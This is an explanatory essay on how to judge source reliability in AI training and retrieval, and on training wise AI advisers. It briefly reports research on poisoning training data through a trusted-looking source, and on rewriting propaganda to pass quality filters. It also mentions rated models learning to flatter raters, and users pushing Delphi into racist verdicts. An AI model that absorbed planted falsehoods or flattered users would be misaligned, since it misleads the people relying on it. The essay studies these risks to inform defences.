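Prelec and colleagues argue that the method can also work on questions nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different public policy. That is an advantage over track records, but all 490 test questions had known answers. A minority of the woman's friends might tell her to refuse her brother the loan and correctly expect to be outnumbered. They may understand something the others have missed, or they may be used to holding an unusual view of family.

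### Human ratings of websites

Companies and fact-checkers also rate news sites directly. NewsGuard, a rating company, uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a site that scores below 60 out of 100 counts as unreliable.

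Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86. The sets generally ranked sites similarly but used very different scales. With a cut-off of 0.60, 80% of the sites in one set would count as unreliable, compared with 29% in another. Part of that gap arises because the sets cover different sites.

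The researchers then estimated the missing ratings and used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best captures how the sites differ. That combination accounted for 68% of the variation and gave each of 11,520 sites a single score. The news agency Reuters scored 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, and Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories, 0.05. The published composite leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because of the company's restrictions, but including them made little difference.

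At least two of the six sets are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, draws on another of the six, Media Bias/Fact Check. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias all the raters share would remain in the composite. They also note that a single score treats everything on a site as equally good, although an unreliable site may reprint accurate Associated Press reports.

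Wikipedia editors judge sources every time they add or delete a reference. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a site's reliability from 52 features of this activity, such as how long references to the site survive and who removes them (*Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, 2024). The training labels came from a list of reliability ratings that English Wikipedia's editors maintain. The classifier doesn't use the text of the references, so it can work in any language.

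In English articles about climate change, the classifier correctly identified 83% of the unreliable sites and 80% of the reliable ones. References to reliable sites tended to last longer. A site was more likely to be unreliable when registered editors, rather than anonymous ones, removed references to it. The classifier worked much less well in smaller languages. On climate change, it clearly beat random guessing in only 44% of the languages with the fewest active editors.

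Editors can delete a source after seeing it on the editors' list, so the list may influence the edits that the classifier uses to predict it. The researchers therefore repeated the English experiment with only the edits made before July 2018, when the list came into use. Accuracy fell noticeably, but the edits still contained useful information about reliability.

Some of the classifier's mistakes show that it predicts which sites editors accept, which is closer to credibility among editors than to how often a site is right. It classed ResearchGate, where academics share papers, as reliable, although the list rates it unreliable because anyone can upload work there. Editors often keep links to it, perhaps because it offers free copies of paywalled papers. In biology articles, the classifier gave *Science-Based Medicine* only a 20% chance of being reliable, although the list rates it reliable.

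It also did poorly when D'Ignazi and colleagues asked it to reproduce Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Only 32% of the sites it marked as low-credibility had that rating. Wikipedia's list classes Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable, so a developer who uses either set of ratings is also choosing which rater to trust.

### Questions with no answer key

Every score based on a record needs some answers that someone can eventually check. Researchers used book covers to settle the disputes between bookshops, and Freebase supplied many of the answers for Google's scores. Truth discovery can run without known answers, but researchers need some to tell whether it has worked.

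*Expert Elicitation* notes that organisations turn to experts when other data don't exist, which makes the experts' accuracy hard to measure. Cooke's seed questions address this by testing the experts on something similar. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends seed questions from the same field as the real ones, preferably predictions rather than questions about the past. For example, someone forecasting sea levels in 2100 can also predict next year's ice loss. A good score is some reason to believe the longer forecast, though the ice may behave differently in a warmer world.

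An analyst could write seed questions only about facts related to what the woman owes her brother, such as what share of people who lent money to a gambling relative later regretted it. A survey could answer that, but an adviser who scored well would have shown only an ability to predict regret.

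## How can reliability be built into training and retrieval?

A reliability score affects an AI system only if a developer uses it. In training, a developer can remove low-scoring pages or label each page with its source, which may help the model learn which sources are reliable. In retrieval, a system can rank reliable pages higher, compare pages with one another, or search only a collection that people have vetted.

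### Keeping the best pages

FineWeb is an open collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb's makers filtered it into a smaller collection, FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those scores and used it to score the whole collection. They kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

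Llama's instructions define "quality" as usefulness for teaching schoolchildren. A page gets one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic and a second for covering the topic at more length, even if the writing is disorganised. It gets a third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from the school curriculum, a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, and a fifth if it suits young pupils perfectly. The team aimed at school level because it didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

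The criteria include neither the page's accuracy nor its author. A clear lesson teaching the myth that the tongue has separate zones for sweet and bitter could score 4. A letter in which a woman explains, ten years later, why she refused to lend her brother money would probably score 0 or 1, because no school teaches the subject.

The filter still produced better models by the usual measures. The team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The gain on ARC is large, though a filter that selects pages resembling schoolbooks could be expected to help most with school questions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting the text of scientific papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts,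 where people often discuss their families.

Because the classifier scores a page by its text, a change of style can change the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose by more. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the increase may be fair by the classifier's own rubric, which rewards coherent writing, but the rewriting can't have made the pages more accurate. Anyone who wants to get propaganda into a training set can rewrite it the same way.

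Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to score 100 pages with the original instructions. On average, the students scored the pages 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The pages were ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that such filters help mostly by removing junk. A classifier trained on a good set and a bad set of pages favours pages that are far from the bad set, whether or not they closely resemble the good one. In some of the paper's experiments, training on the filtered pages even worked better than training on the good set. The Chinese company StepFun uses filters in roughly this way for its large model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Six small scorers sort web pages into five tiers, and the company discards the bottom two.

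### Telling the model where a page came from

Filtering is a crude way to use information about a source, because it either keeps a page or discards it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, kept every page and, for the first 90% of pretraining, began each document with its web address, in a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covered only the document, so the model never had to predict the address. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trained on text without addresses. Without the cooldown, a model tested without addresses scored 50.3 on average across ten tests, against 55.7 for a model trained in the standard way.

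With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored an average of 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so the addresses cut the data needed by a third. The method also helped at the other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The gains varied by test. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a set of elementary science questions and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, but fell by 1.6 on a test of social common sense. The team had the resources for only one training run per experiment, so the smaller differences may be noise.

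In the knuckle example, a model trained with web addresses can learn to give "arthritis" a high probability after a forum's address and a low one after a medical site's. But the cooldown uses the same mixture of documents without addresses, so the model still predicts best there by giving "arthritis" 70%, unless the text itself reveals the source. Labels may therefore leave the default answer unchanged, so that someone has to name a good source when using the model.

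Gao and colleagues tried this by putting an address in front of each test question. One was Fact Monster, a trivia website, and the other was 4chan. These are the percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| ARC, easy questions | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
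| ARC, hard questions | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |

Starting from Wikipedia's address also made the model write less toxic text. So the model had learned to associate addresses with different kinds of writing, and giving it a suitable address helped it answer correctly.

The model may not have learned which sites are reliable, because invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com, which never appeared in training, also improved scores. It was responding to how credible the name sounds rather than to the site's reliability, and a hoaxer could register a similar name in a few minutes.

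Another result supports this. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. Labelling pages by topic did nearly as well, at 56.6. The model apparently benefits from labels that group documents together, even when the labels themselves are meaningless. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or may simply organise what it learns better without distinguishing good groups from bad. Only the first would help with reliability, and their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

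Later researchers have mostly studied which labels reduce the amount of training data a model needs. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough, but that adding them to web addresses brings no further gain.

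Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, so the experimenters knew what kind of source had produced each text. Models trained with labels did better when the prompt was long enough to reveal the kind of source, and worse when it was too short. This is probably because training with labels gives a model less practice at inferring the source from the words alone. If the result holds for real language, it matters for chatbots, because a short question like "does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" contains few clues to the kind of source.

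### Can a model learn whom to trust?

Two older experiments tested more directly whether training teaches a model to believe one source over another. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The team trained GPT-3 on this text and then asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the outlets' conflicting descriptions.

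| How often TechNews matched the unattributed text | How often GPT-3 then gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had learned which outlet was usually right and applied that to new cases without being told to. In the last row neither outlet was better, so one would expect a figure near 50%. The task only required the model to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

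In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked whether a source's record also changes how much a model learns from that source later. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings, or tags. One tag marked reliable statements, which fitted the answers (for example, that xyz was a queen), and the other marked unreliable statements, which didn't.

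The team then trained the same model on statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. Every new statement was correct, so only the tags could indicate which to believe. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

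The reasons are unclear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that training on a statement with the reliable tag tended to push the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on the matching questions, even before the model had seen either. But on one test, the model absorbed statements with a new tag better than those with the reliable one, which the team couldn't explain. The model may partly have learned to ignore the unreliable source instead of trusting the reliable one.

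Models can also rely too heavily on such tags. When the tags were right about reliability 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad tag, even though other training text contradicted the false ones. A site could therefore publish accurate articles for years and then slip in a few lies that a model might absorb. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models might be easy to poison.

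Both experiments used small artificial datasets and models that are now very old. Nobody appears to have repeated either on real pretraining text. The closest larger studies, on web addresses, measure test scores or knowledge of different countries, not which source a model's answers follow when two sources conflict. Today's models could plausibly learn something about reliability during pretraining, since they can rank famous newspapers quite well, but that ranking could also come from text in which people discuss the newspapers.

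In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text, which the experimenters had made sure was true. On the real web, a model that learned trust from agreement would also trust sites that repeat popular misconceptions, as truth discovery methods do.

### Reranking search results

Retrieval gives a developer more control, because the system can look up a page's source before the model reads it. Most systems turn the question and each page into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fetch the pages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply that similarity by a reliability prior, a number set in advance for each type of source:

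score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the page, s is its source type and λ is the prior. They chose the priors for health information by hand, giving 0.95 to peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 to government pages, 0.75 to established news, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to user posts and 0.30 to AI-written text.

Suppose someone asks whether cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis, and the system finds three pages. The similarities here are made up, but the priors are the ones above:

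| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post blaming knuckle cracking for arthritis | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Peer-reviewed study of people who crack their knuckles | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Peer-reviewed trial of an arthritis drug | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The blog post ranks first by similarity alone. Adding the prior moves it to last and puts the study that answers the question first, but it also puts the drug trial, which has nothing to do with knuckles, above the blog post. With these priors, a peer-reviewed paper ranks above a blog post whenever it is at least 53% as similar to the question (0.50/0.95). If the only page that answered the question were a good doctor's blog, the system might rank it below papers about something else.

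Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents and ten questions. The system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of those five that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. It is surprising that a prior about reliability had this effect, because the test defined relevance by topic alone. Presumably the on-topic documents in this collection mostly came from highly rated types of source, which might not be true elsewhere.

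The team had planted ten misleading documents, all labelled as written by users or by AI. Reranking with the prior only reduced their share of the 50 places from 16 to 14, and on two questions they took more places than before. This is probably because reranking can only reorder what the search has already found, so if few of the 15 pages are good, bad ones will fill the remaining places. Planted pages with false labels were even harder to suppress, since a page that passes as a government agency's gets the government's prior.

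A developer could instead train a model to estimate the prior from the page itself. *TRACE* (2025) describes a model with about a billion parameters that reads an article and gives it a reliability score between 0.1 and 1, based on factors such as whether its claims are verifiable and its evidence transparent. Its developers tested it on sources that were not in its training set, so that it couldn't do well just by memorising which sites are good. Such a model could give the good doctor's blog a high score. But a false article that cites impressive statistics could fool it, as it can fool quality classifiers.

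Another option is to leave the order of the pages alone and state each page's reliability in the prompt. This works only if the model uses that information. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards hints that the prompt described as never right, and they moved further on average for a source described as 1% accurate than for one described as 5% accurate. Reranking doesn't depend on how the model handles reliability information, because it can keep unreliable pages out of the prompt.

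### Credibility from agreement

CrEst, a method from Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, needs no priors. It estimates how credible each retrieved page is from how well it agrees with the others. The method imagines an ideal, true document that nobody has seen, and gives a page a higher score the closer its embedding is to that document's:

credibility of page i = 1 / dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the expected squared distance between page i and the ideal document. Nobody can measure dᵢ directly, but the distances between pages are easy to measure. If the pages' errors are unrelated, the squared distance between any two pages should equal the sum of their own distances from the truth. With three pages, that gives three equations and three unknowns, and the solution for page A is:

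d(A) = ½ × [δ(A,B) + δ(A,C) − δ(B,C)]

where δ is the squared distance between two pages. Suppose δ(A,B) is 3, δ(A,C) is 9 and δ(B,C) is 10. Then A's distance from the truth is ½ × (3 + 9 − 10) = 1. The same formula gives 2 for B and 8 for C, so A has a credibility of 1, B of 0.5 and C of 0.125. The outlier gets the least weight, and nobody had to know anything about the three sources.

Now suppose A is right, and B and C are copies of one false page. The distance between B and C is zero, and each is 9 from A. The formula then puts A at a distance of 9 from the truth and B and C at zero, which makes the copies infinitely credible. CrEst has no step for detecting copies. Copying causes the same failure when a program scores bookshops by their agreement.

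The method also fails if most of the retrieved pages share a mistake, even if none of them copied another. Adila and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite a 2016 analysis to argue that most retrieved pages are usually reasonably reliable. That may be true for most questions, but it is least likely to be true where a misconception is popular, which is where a system most needs help. If only one specialist has noticed the error, that specialist's page would get the lowest score. Similar embeddings also don't guarantee agreement, because a page saying that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and one denying it use nearly the same words.

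Once it has the scores, CrEst can write "low", "medium" or "high" credibility beside each page in the prompt. It does this several times with scores from different embedding models, then picks the answer most similar to the others. If the developer has access to the model's internals, CrEst can instead reduce the model's attention to low-scoring pages. On four sets of factual questions, the labels raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 1.8 to 7.0 points. Gemma 7B's results were erratic, with a gain of 31 points on one set and a loss of 4 on another.

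Adila and colleagues also corrupted between 20% and 80% of the pages that contained the right answer, replacing that answer with another of the same kind. CrEst generally held up better than a rival method that asks the model to reason about each page. But as they corrupted more pages, the good pages were no longer more similar to one another than the bad ones were, and the scores became less informative.

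### A vetted library or the open web?

A developer can avoid scoring pages by limiting search to a collection that people have checked. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with open web search for Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but independent Icelandic website that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was about to hold a referendum on reopening talks to join the EU, and the site was preparing to answer questions with Google's Gemini models.

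The system answered 287 questions twice, once using only about 670 articles that experts had written for the site between 2011 and 2013, and once searching the web. Between early May and the start of July 2026, five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews saying the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
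| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Of reviews where the question was addressed: publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| Of reviews where the question was addressed: factually accurate | 89% | 85% |

The web covered far more questions, but its sources were worse. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for being untrustworthy and the rest for being irrelevant. Reviewers often complained about partisan outlets and opinion pieces.

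The 6% and 35% figures are not directly comparable, though. Reviewers could flag a curated article only for being out of date, because editors had already approved it, so the study assumed rather than tested that the curated articles were trustworthy. The web figure also rests mostly on single opinions, since two reviewers both flagged a source for only six answers. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers' own views on the EU may have influenced which outlets they distrusted.

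When the curated system failed to answer, it nearly always returned a message that its material didn't cover the question. The collection was finished in 2013, for example, so it contained little about a referendum in 2026. On a subject like this, such a refusal is much better than a confident answer from a partisan blog. The obvious remedy is to write more articles, although somebody has to pay for them and keep them current.

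Weak sources were hard to detect by reading the answer. Web answers with a flagged source did about as well as the others at staying within scope, reading well and avoiding made-up claims. The reviewer was less willing to publish them, so a careful editor might catch some weak sourcing, but an ordinary reader probably wouldn't.

The web version's instructions already included a list of trusted sites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without the list, and found that it raised the share of citations that went to listed sites from 12% to 21%. Asking a model to prefer good sources is evidently much less effective than controlling what it can search. Small technical changes can matter as much. The original system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. In the later test, which collected citations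 in a different format a few days apart, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

A sensible compromise would be to search the vetted collection first, use the open web only when that fails, and tell the reader which one the answer came from. Einarsson and colleagues suggest something similar, letting web answers draw on the site's own articles. Reviewers assessed 179 questions in both versions, and the web version answered 82 that the curated version did not, so readers would still often rely on the web.

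### What each method has to know

All of these methods need some knowledge in advance, and a method that seems to need none usually relies on the majority being right. The methods differ in how they handle a reliable source that publishes something outside its field, such as a medical journal's editorial about tax.

| Method | What it needs in advance | A reliable source outside its domain |
|---|---|---|
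| Quality classifier | A definition of quality and scored examples | Gets no special trust, but passes if the page is well written |
| Source labels in training | Each page's address | Could learn where a source is weak, if other text shows it |
| Reliability prior | A rating for each source or type of source | Keeps its full rating |
| CrEst | Nothing about sources, but most pages must be right | Counts like any other page |
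| Curated collection | Editors who can judge each article | Depends on whether the editors notice |

The reliability prior is the most vulnerable to this problem. Guan notes that credibility depends on the claim, which a single rating for each source can't capture. In the Icelandic study, Vísir, a mainstream news site that most of the public considers independent, drew eight flags. Every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. One rating for the whole site would be too low for its news or too high for its opinion pages.

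A developer could give a source a high prior only on subjects where it has been tested, and treat it as an unknown source on all others. This might be more practical than giving each source a separate prior for each subject. Eight types of source and 20 subjects would already require 160 priors, and rating individual websites would require millions, most with no track record to support them.

That rule would work reasonably well for the woman deciding about a loan. Research on relapse among gamblers would get a high prior on whether her brother is likely to gamble the money away. But the system wouldn't know how reliable any source is on what she owes him, so it would fall back on similarity to her question. CrEst would favour whatever advice most of the retrieved pages gave. A curated collection could do better than either, but only if its editors had already decided whose advice about families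 was worth including.

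## Should an AI learn from chosen wise people, the public or written principles?

A vetted collection can hold good advice about families only if its editors already know whose advice is good. Developers who train a model to give such advice have the same problem, and they can't solve it with test questions. They could choose people they consider wise, ask the public, or write down principles and train the model on them.

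### Four ways to train a wise adviser

In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, a prize-winning essay, the AI safety researcher Chris Leong compares four methods:

| Method | What the model learns from | Main difficulty, according to Leong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The words of particular people the developer considers wise | Getting enough good data from them, and their permission |
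| Ratings (the "direct approach") | People's scores for how wise its answers are | The model may learn to seem wise |
| Principles | A theory of what wisdom is | Nobody is likely to finish the theory |
| Sayings (the "scattergun approach") | A fixed stock of maxims and anecdotes, and ratings of which ones helped | The stock is limited and the sayings don't fit together |

A complete theory of wisdom would give the most coherent advice, but Leong doubts that even fifty years would be enough to produce one. Each new theory would probably reveal large blind spots in the one before, and a model built on an unfinished theory would inherit its blind spots.

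The stock of sayings is easy to build and fairly safe, because a model that can only pick from a fixed list has little room to manipulate anyone. But it doesn't help much. The woman whose brother gambles might get "blood is thicker than water" and "neither a borrower nor a lender be", and she would still have to work out which one applied to her.

### The case for imitation

Leong prefers imitation. The developer would start with a model trained on ordinary web text, then train it on progressively better material, such as published philosophy essays and records of serious discussions. Next, the developer would train it on the words of everyone they had identified as wise. Finally, they would make a separate version of the model for each person, and these simulated advisers could discuss a problem with one another.

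Suppose a lab does this with a retired family-court judge, and the woman asks the model about the loan. It might take years to find out whether the answer was wise, if anyone ever could. But the lab can ask the judge whether she would have given that answer. If the judge were dead, the lab could hold back some of her letters and test whether the model predicted them. Leong also thinks a model that games this test would do less harm, because it would mislead people about what the judge would say rather than about what is true.

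This is an advantage because it gives the imitation a track record even on questions where advice itself can't have one. However, the record measures only how closely the model matches the judge. If she was too hard on gamblers for thirty years, a perfect imitation of her will be too hard on them as well.

Imitation also keeps each person's outlook whole. Leong's example is that the investor Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but a mixture of the two could be foolish. With the loan, one adviser might tell the woman to lend nothing and have her brother to dinner every Sunday, while another might tell her to lend the money and never mention it again. A model that averaged their views might suggest lending half and asking about it every week, which could well be worse than either. Ratings from many different people tend to produce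 this kind of blend.

Leong expects users to be more careful with imitations, too. If the simulated judge disagrees with a simulated priest, the woman can see that neither is infallible. She might accept the same advice much less critically from a single system that its maker advertised as wise.

### Objections to imitation

Somebody has to choose the wise people. Leong replies that developers already make a similar choice when they recruit raters and write instructions for them, and that naming the people at least makes the choice visible. That seems right, because the public can look up a judge's record and object to her but can't do that with a thousand anonymous raters. Different groups could also choose different figures.

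Leong's other replies are less convincing. One is that the first people chosen could help the developer find others it had missed. But Levy's point about trust applies to this too, since people tend to recommend those who already think as they do, and a charismatic fraud would recommend his followers. Leong also expects many of the choices to make little difference, because different wise people would often give similar advice and a well-run debate would limit the influence of a bad choice. The essay gives no evidence for this. It is plausible when the question is whether the woman should find out how much her brother owes before she decides, but much less so when the question is what she owes him, on which thoughtful people have long disagreed.

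Scarce data is a more practical problem. Many historical figures left plenty of writing but can't produce more, and the wisest living people may refuse to take part. Those who do take part can answer new questions, especially where the model is unsure what they would say, and write out reasoning they would normally think too obvious to mention. For the dead, Leong suggests asking scholars what the person might have said and training a separate model for each major interpretation of the person's work, though the results would then depend a good deal on the scholars.

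Leong acknowledges that even wise people contradict themselves. A living adviser can reconsider two conflicting answers and decide which to keep. That may remove the contradiction, but it won't make someone who is wise about divorce wise about debt. Johnson and colleagues hold that most people are wise on some occasions and foolish on others, so an AI trained on everything a person has said would also learn from the foolish occasions.

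Finally, an adviser may never have met the situation a user describes. The judge, for example, may have retired before people could bet on their phones. Leong answers that people invent new principles when their old ones don't fit, and expects imitations to do the same. On this view, choosing a person also means choosing how they reason about unfamiliar problems. Consulting several imitations would reduce the damage if one of them reasoned badly. It is an open question whether a model can learn this kind of reasoning from a person's past words, because it might learn the judge's opinions and phrasing but not how she would change her mind.

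Leong has since become less committed to imitation. Posting on the forum LessWrong as Chris_Leong in May 2025, Leong still called imitation particularly promising but wrote that it would be arrogant to assume it was the one true path, and shifted towards encouraging many kinds of work on wise advisers. More recent comments, collected on the page *If this timeline is correct, what do you think people should do?*, raise a different concern, that making AI systems wiser may mostly speed up AI development in general.

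### Asking people which answers are wise

Rating answers is the easiest method to adopt, since companies already train models on human preferences. Leong thinks wisdom is an especially bad target for it. The general problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Raters can't wait several years to see how advice about a loan turned out, so they reward advice that sounds wise at the time. The model may also infer a rater's views from how a question is phrased and agree with them.

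Raters can also overrate vague advice. Leong imagines a rater, Adam, who marks an answer as wise because he reads it sensibly, supplying much of the wisdom himself. Another user, Bob, reads the same words differently and does something very unwise.

People rate AI moral advice highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

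The title rightly refers to perceived expertise, since these ratings measure credibility. Because of the credentials problem, people who need moral advice may be unable to tell whether it is correct. They may also mistake agreement for quality. According to *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025), people's opinions of an AI's moral verdicts depend partly on whether the verdicts match their beliefs and partly on their general attitude to AI.

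The contest also suited GPT-4o because people judged it by saying which answers they liked, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on human preferences. Appiah had been writing for newspaper readers, who may enjoy an answer that annoys them. GPT-4o's advice may still have been good. Ordinary people can recognise some marks of good judgement, such as noticing that the loan affects the woman's children. High scores for thoughtfulness may partly reflect that, though a flattering adviser could get the same scores.

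### Delphi and the judgement of the crowd

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was an attempt to learn morality from ordinary people. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. A user types a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child".

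Delphi's verdicts on situations it hadn't seen before matched the crowd's 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. This comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on judgements from the same collection. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the prompt included some examples. These scores measure how well a system predicts the crowd's judgements, so a system that reproduced all of them, including the prejudiced ones, would score 100%.

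Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951. But Rawls wanted competent judges who had looked into a real conflict, while Delphi's judgements came from paid online workers, mostly white Americans, who read very short descriptions. Many of the descriptions came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers tended to reflect the moral outlook of the groups that supplied the judgements.

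The institute put Delphi online, and the public had sent it more than four million queries by the time *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) was revised. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, reported that Delphi called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. Other users quickly got it to produce racist and pro-genocide verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

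To measure such biases, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of about 8,000 cases, most often for poor or homeless people and for people from certain parts of the world. When the statements said people *should* have the right, the failure rate fell to 0.2%. The crowd's judgements apparently mixed beliefs about how the world is with beliefs about how it should be, and the wording of the statement determined which Delphi reproduced.

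### The objection to averaging

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole idea of learning morality from crowds. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the truth. The ox had a single weight that a scale could measure, but they argue that moral questions aren't like that, so treating the average judgement as correct is a category error. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe are hostile towards Roma people. A model that learned from a crowd there could learn that discrimination is acceptable.

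A moral realist, who believes that moral questions have right answers, can still accept their example. The average guess about the ox was accurate because some people guessed too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancelled out. Prejudices don't cancel out when most people share them, just as most people who are wrong about knuckle cracking are wrong in the same way. A moral realist therefore has as much reason as anyone to distrust the crowd on questions where most people share a prejudice.

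Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. Polling people about what they think is descriptive, but a program that answers "it's wrong" tells its user what to do. They also object that Delphi takes no part in the arguments through which societies have changed their moral views, on slavery for instance, and that nobody is accountable for its verdicts. They conclude that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy". Their case is persuasive against using Delphi as an adviser, but it applies less to more modest uses. Jiang and colleagues showed that Delphi could help to detect hate speech and to steer a story-writing program towards kinder sentences.

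Critics also point to Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. A system that doesn't separate the two may blame people for being ill.

Jiang and colleagues accept that the crowd's judgements need correcting. They collected new judgements on topics where the public version had gone wrong, and training on these cut the failures on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a version that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules, such as not killing, and looks for the most consistent overall answer. They meant it for queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where "jobs" can outweigh "genocide" in Delphi's verdict. Rawls similarly came to think that ethics should adjust principles and judgements to fit each other.

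### Principles from the public

Members of the public can also propose principles directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer them from judgments about particular cases. Anthropic had already developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to supply the principles. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to submit statements about how an AI system should behave and to vote on one another's. The researchers selected statements with broad support, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result.

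The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on principles that Anthropic had written, and it did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. But these tests don't measure wisdom, so a model could do well on all of them and still give the woman poor advice about her brother.

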